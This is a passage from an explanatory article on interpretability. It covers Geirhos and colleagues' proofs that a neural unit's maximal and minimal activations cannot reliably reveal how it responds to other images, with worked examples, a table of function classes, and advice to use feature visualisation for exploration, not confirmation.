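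$$\| f' - D(\Phi(f')) \|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two functions. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, and the activation has its minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and its maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. The first function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays there. The decoder receives the same four pieces of information in both cases, so it has to make the same predictions. At $x = 0.5$ the true values are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

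The second theorem concerns an easier task, which is to decide whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint between them, and let $\mathbf{1}_{f > m}$ be 1 for images whose activation exceeds $m$ and 0 for all others. For every decoder and every function in the class that is not constant, there is again a function $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\| \mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m} \|_\infty = 1$$

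In other words, the decoder gives the wrong answer for at least one image.

### Two units with the same maximum

The functions in the proof have flat stretches, where many inputs tie for the highest or lowest activation. The same problem can arise without ties. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe a picture: $a$ for how clearly it shows a dumbbell and $b$ for how clearly it shows an arm. Two units respond as follows:

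$$f = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad g = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

Both units have their only minimum at (0, 0), where the activation is 0, and their only maximum at (1, 1), where it is 1. A perfect visualisation of either unit therefore shows a dumbbell with an arm. But for a dumbbell without an arm, at (1, 0), the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

If a decoder predicts 0.9 for this picture, it is correct for the first unit and 0.8 too high for the second. If it predicts 0.5, it is off by 0.4 for both. If it only has to choose the closer extreme, choosing the maximum is correct for the first unit and wrong for the second.

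Both functions are affine, meaning they are weighted sums of the inputs, possibly plus a constant. In their proof for affine functions of two inputs, Geirhos and colleagues state that one can recover the function exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0). The dumbbell example is an exception, because the maximum at (1, 1) reveals only the sum of the two weights. Their theorem still holds, since it makes no guarantee about the error in this case.

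A constraint on the image can make the maximum more informative. Suppose the search must keep $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, much like the fixed norm in the 2009 method. The maximum is then at about (0.99, 0.11) for the first unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the second, so the two pictures look different. Geirhos and colleagues note that the best image for an affine function under such a constraint is proportional to the weights. This applies to first-layer filters but not to units in deeper layers, which are not affine.

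### How much one would need to know

The table summarises the results for ten classes of function. "No" means that the extremes do not guarantee a reliable prediction, although a prediction may still be right.

| What the user knows about the function | Can one predict the activation, even approximately? | Can one tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No |
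| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of affine pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

If a function is monotonic, increasing an input either never lowers the activation or never raises it. A convex function never rises above the line segment joining any two points on its graph. Knowing that a function is convex might allow a better decoder than the halfway guess, but the decoder's largest error would still be at least a quarter of the range for some functions.

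A limit on steepness helps because images close to the maximum must have high activations. In the example with a single number $x$, the activation rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. If it can never rise by more than 1 per unit of $x$, the function must be a straight line, and the decoder can predict every value. If the limit is 2, both functions from the proof are possible. But adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers can be very steep.

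If simpler functions are easier to infer from their extremes, units that behave more linearly should also be easier for people to predict. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 84 GoogLeNet units from an earlier experiment with human participants. For each unit, they started activation maximisation from the 20 photographs that activated it most and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for a linear function. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). But the correlation weakened over longer stretches of the search, and a second measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight path, had almost no correlation with people's performance (0.02, p = 0.86). Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

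### Worst cases and real units

The theorems are worst-case results. They show that for any given decoder there is some function on which it fails, but not that training is likely to produce such a function. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn easily. The table's row on trained networks doesn't show that such functions are likely in practice, because its proof uses training data chosen to suit the function. How often training on real photographs produces misleading units is an open problem. Geirhos and colleagues think solving it would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce.

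The error is also measured as a worst case over every possible image, and most possible images are noise. A decoder could do badly on some of them and still do well on photographs. Suppose it predicts $(a + b)/2$ for both units in the dumbbell example. Its largest error is 0.4, for a dumbbell without an arm or an arm without a dumbbell. If the two nearly always appear together, a typical photograph might have $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$. The activations are then 0.79 and 0.71, and the decoder predicts 0.75 for both. It does well on ordinary photographs even though it makes the same prediction for both units, but it fails on the rare photograph where their activations differ widely, such as one of a dumbbell on a rack.

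This may partly explain why people who saw synthetic images could pick the more strongly activating of two photographs 65 to 82 per cent of the time. Their task resembled the one in the second theorem but was easier, because the photographs came from the extremes of the ranking. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between these results and their proofs, because a person's way of reading the synthetic images can happen to suit a particular unit. But for every unit that a person predicts correctly, there is a possible function with the same extremes for which the same reading fails, and the researchers know of no way to tell the two apart in advance.

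However, the second function matters in practice only if real networks contain units like it. In the experiments, most of the channels came from a trained network and were not selected for clear images, yet participants still did better than chance on average. Units that respond as people expect therefore seem to be more common in that network than units that do not, at least when the photographs are extreme, but the average result does not show whether the picture of a particular unit is reliable.

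Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that the low similarity in most layers could explain why natural images helped participants in experiments more than synthetic images did. This is plausible, but it is untested because they measured similarity for class units, while the experiments with participants concerned channels inside the network.

### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation for exploration and not for confirmation. On their conference poster, they equate exploration with generating hypotheses. They also recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the similarity check on it, and warn regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualisations of networks that somebody else trained.

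*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) presents visualisations of the class "llama" that contain the diamond-shaped mesh of metal fences, which often appear in photographs of llamas and alpacas. This suggests that the network treats a fence as evidence of a llama. One could test this by covering the fences in photographs of llamas, or adding fences to photographs of other animals, and measuring the "llama" score.

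Repeated searches can suggest further hypotheses. In the same work, six searches with identical settings and the same starting noise produced similar but not identical pictures of a class. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports similar variation for a model that predicts brain activity. When the target was the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, repeated searches consistently produced face-like pictures, but the one with the highest activation was not the clearest face. The paper therefore recommends inspecting several results and choosing a representative one by eye. Choosing by eye is reasonable for exploration but would be circular as confirmation, because a researcher who expects a face would choose the picture that looks most like one.

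Photographs that strongly activate a unit avoid one of these problems, since they pass the similarity check by definition. But the theoretical argument still applies to them, because two functions can have the same ten highest-ranking photographs and respond very differently to the rest.

Measuring responses between the extremes addresses this problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a study of SAE features in GoogLeNet, combines visualisations with photographs whose activations fall in ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's highest activation. It also tests curve detectors on artificial images of curves. In the dumbbell example, where the user knows that both units compute weighted sums, a single photograph of a dumbbell without an arm would be enough to tell them apart.
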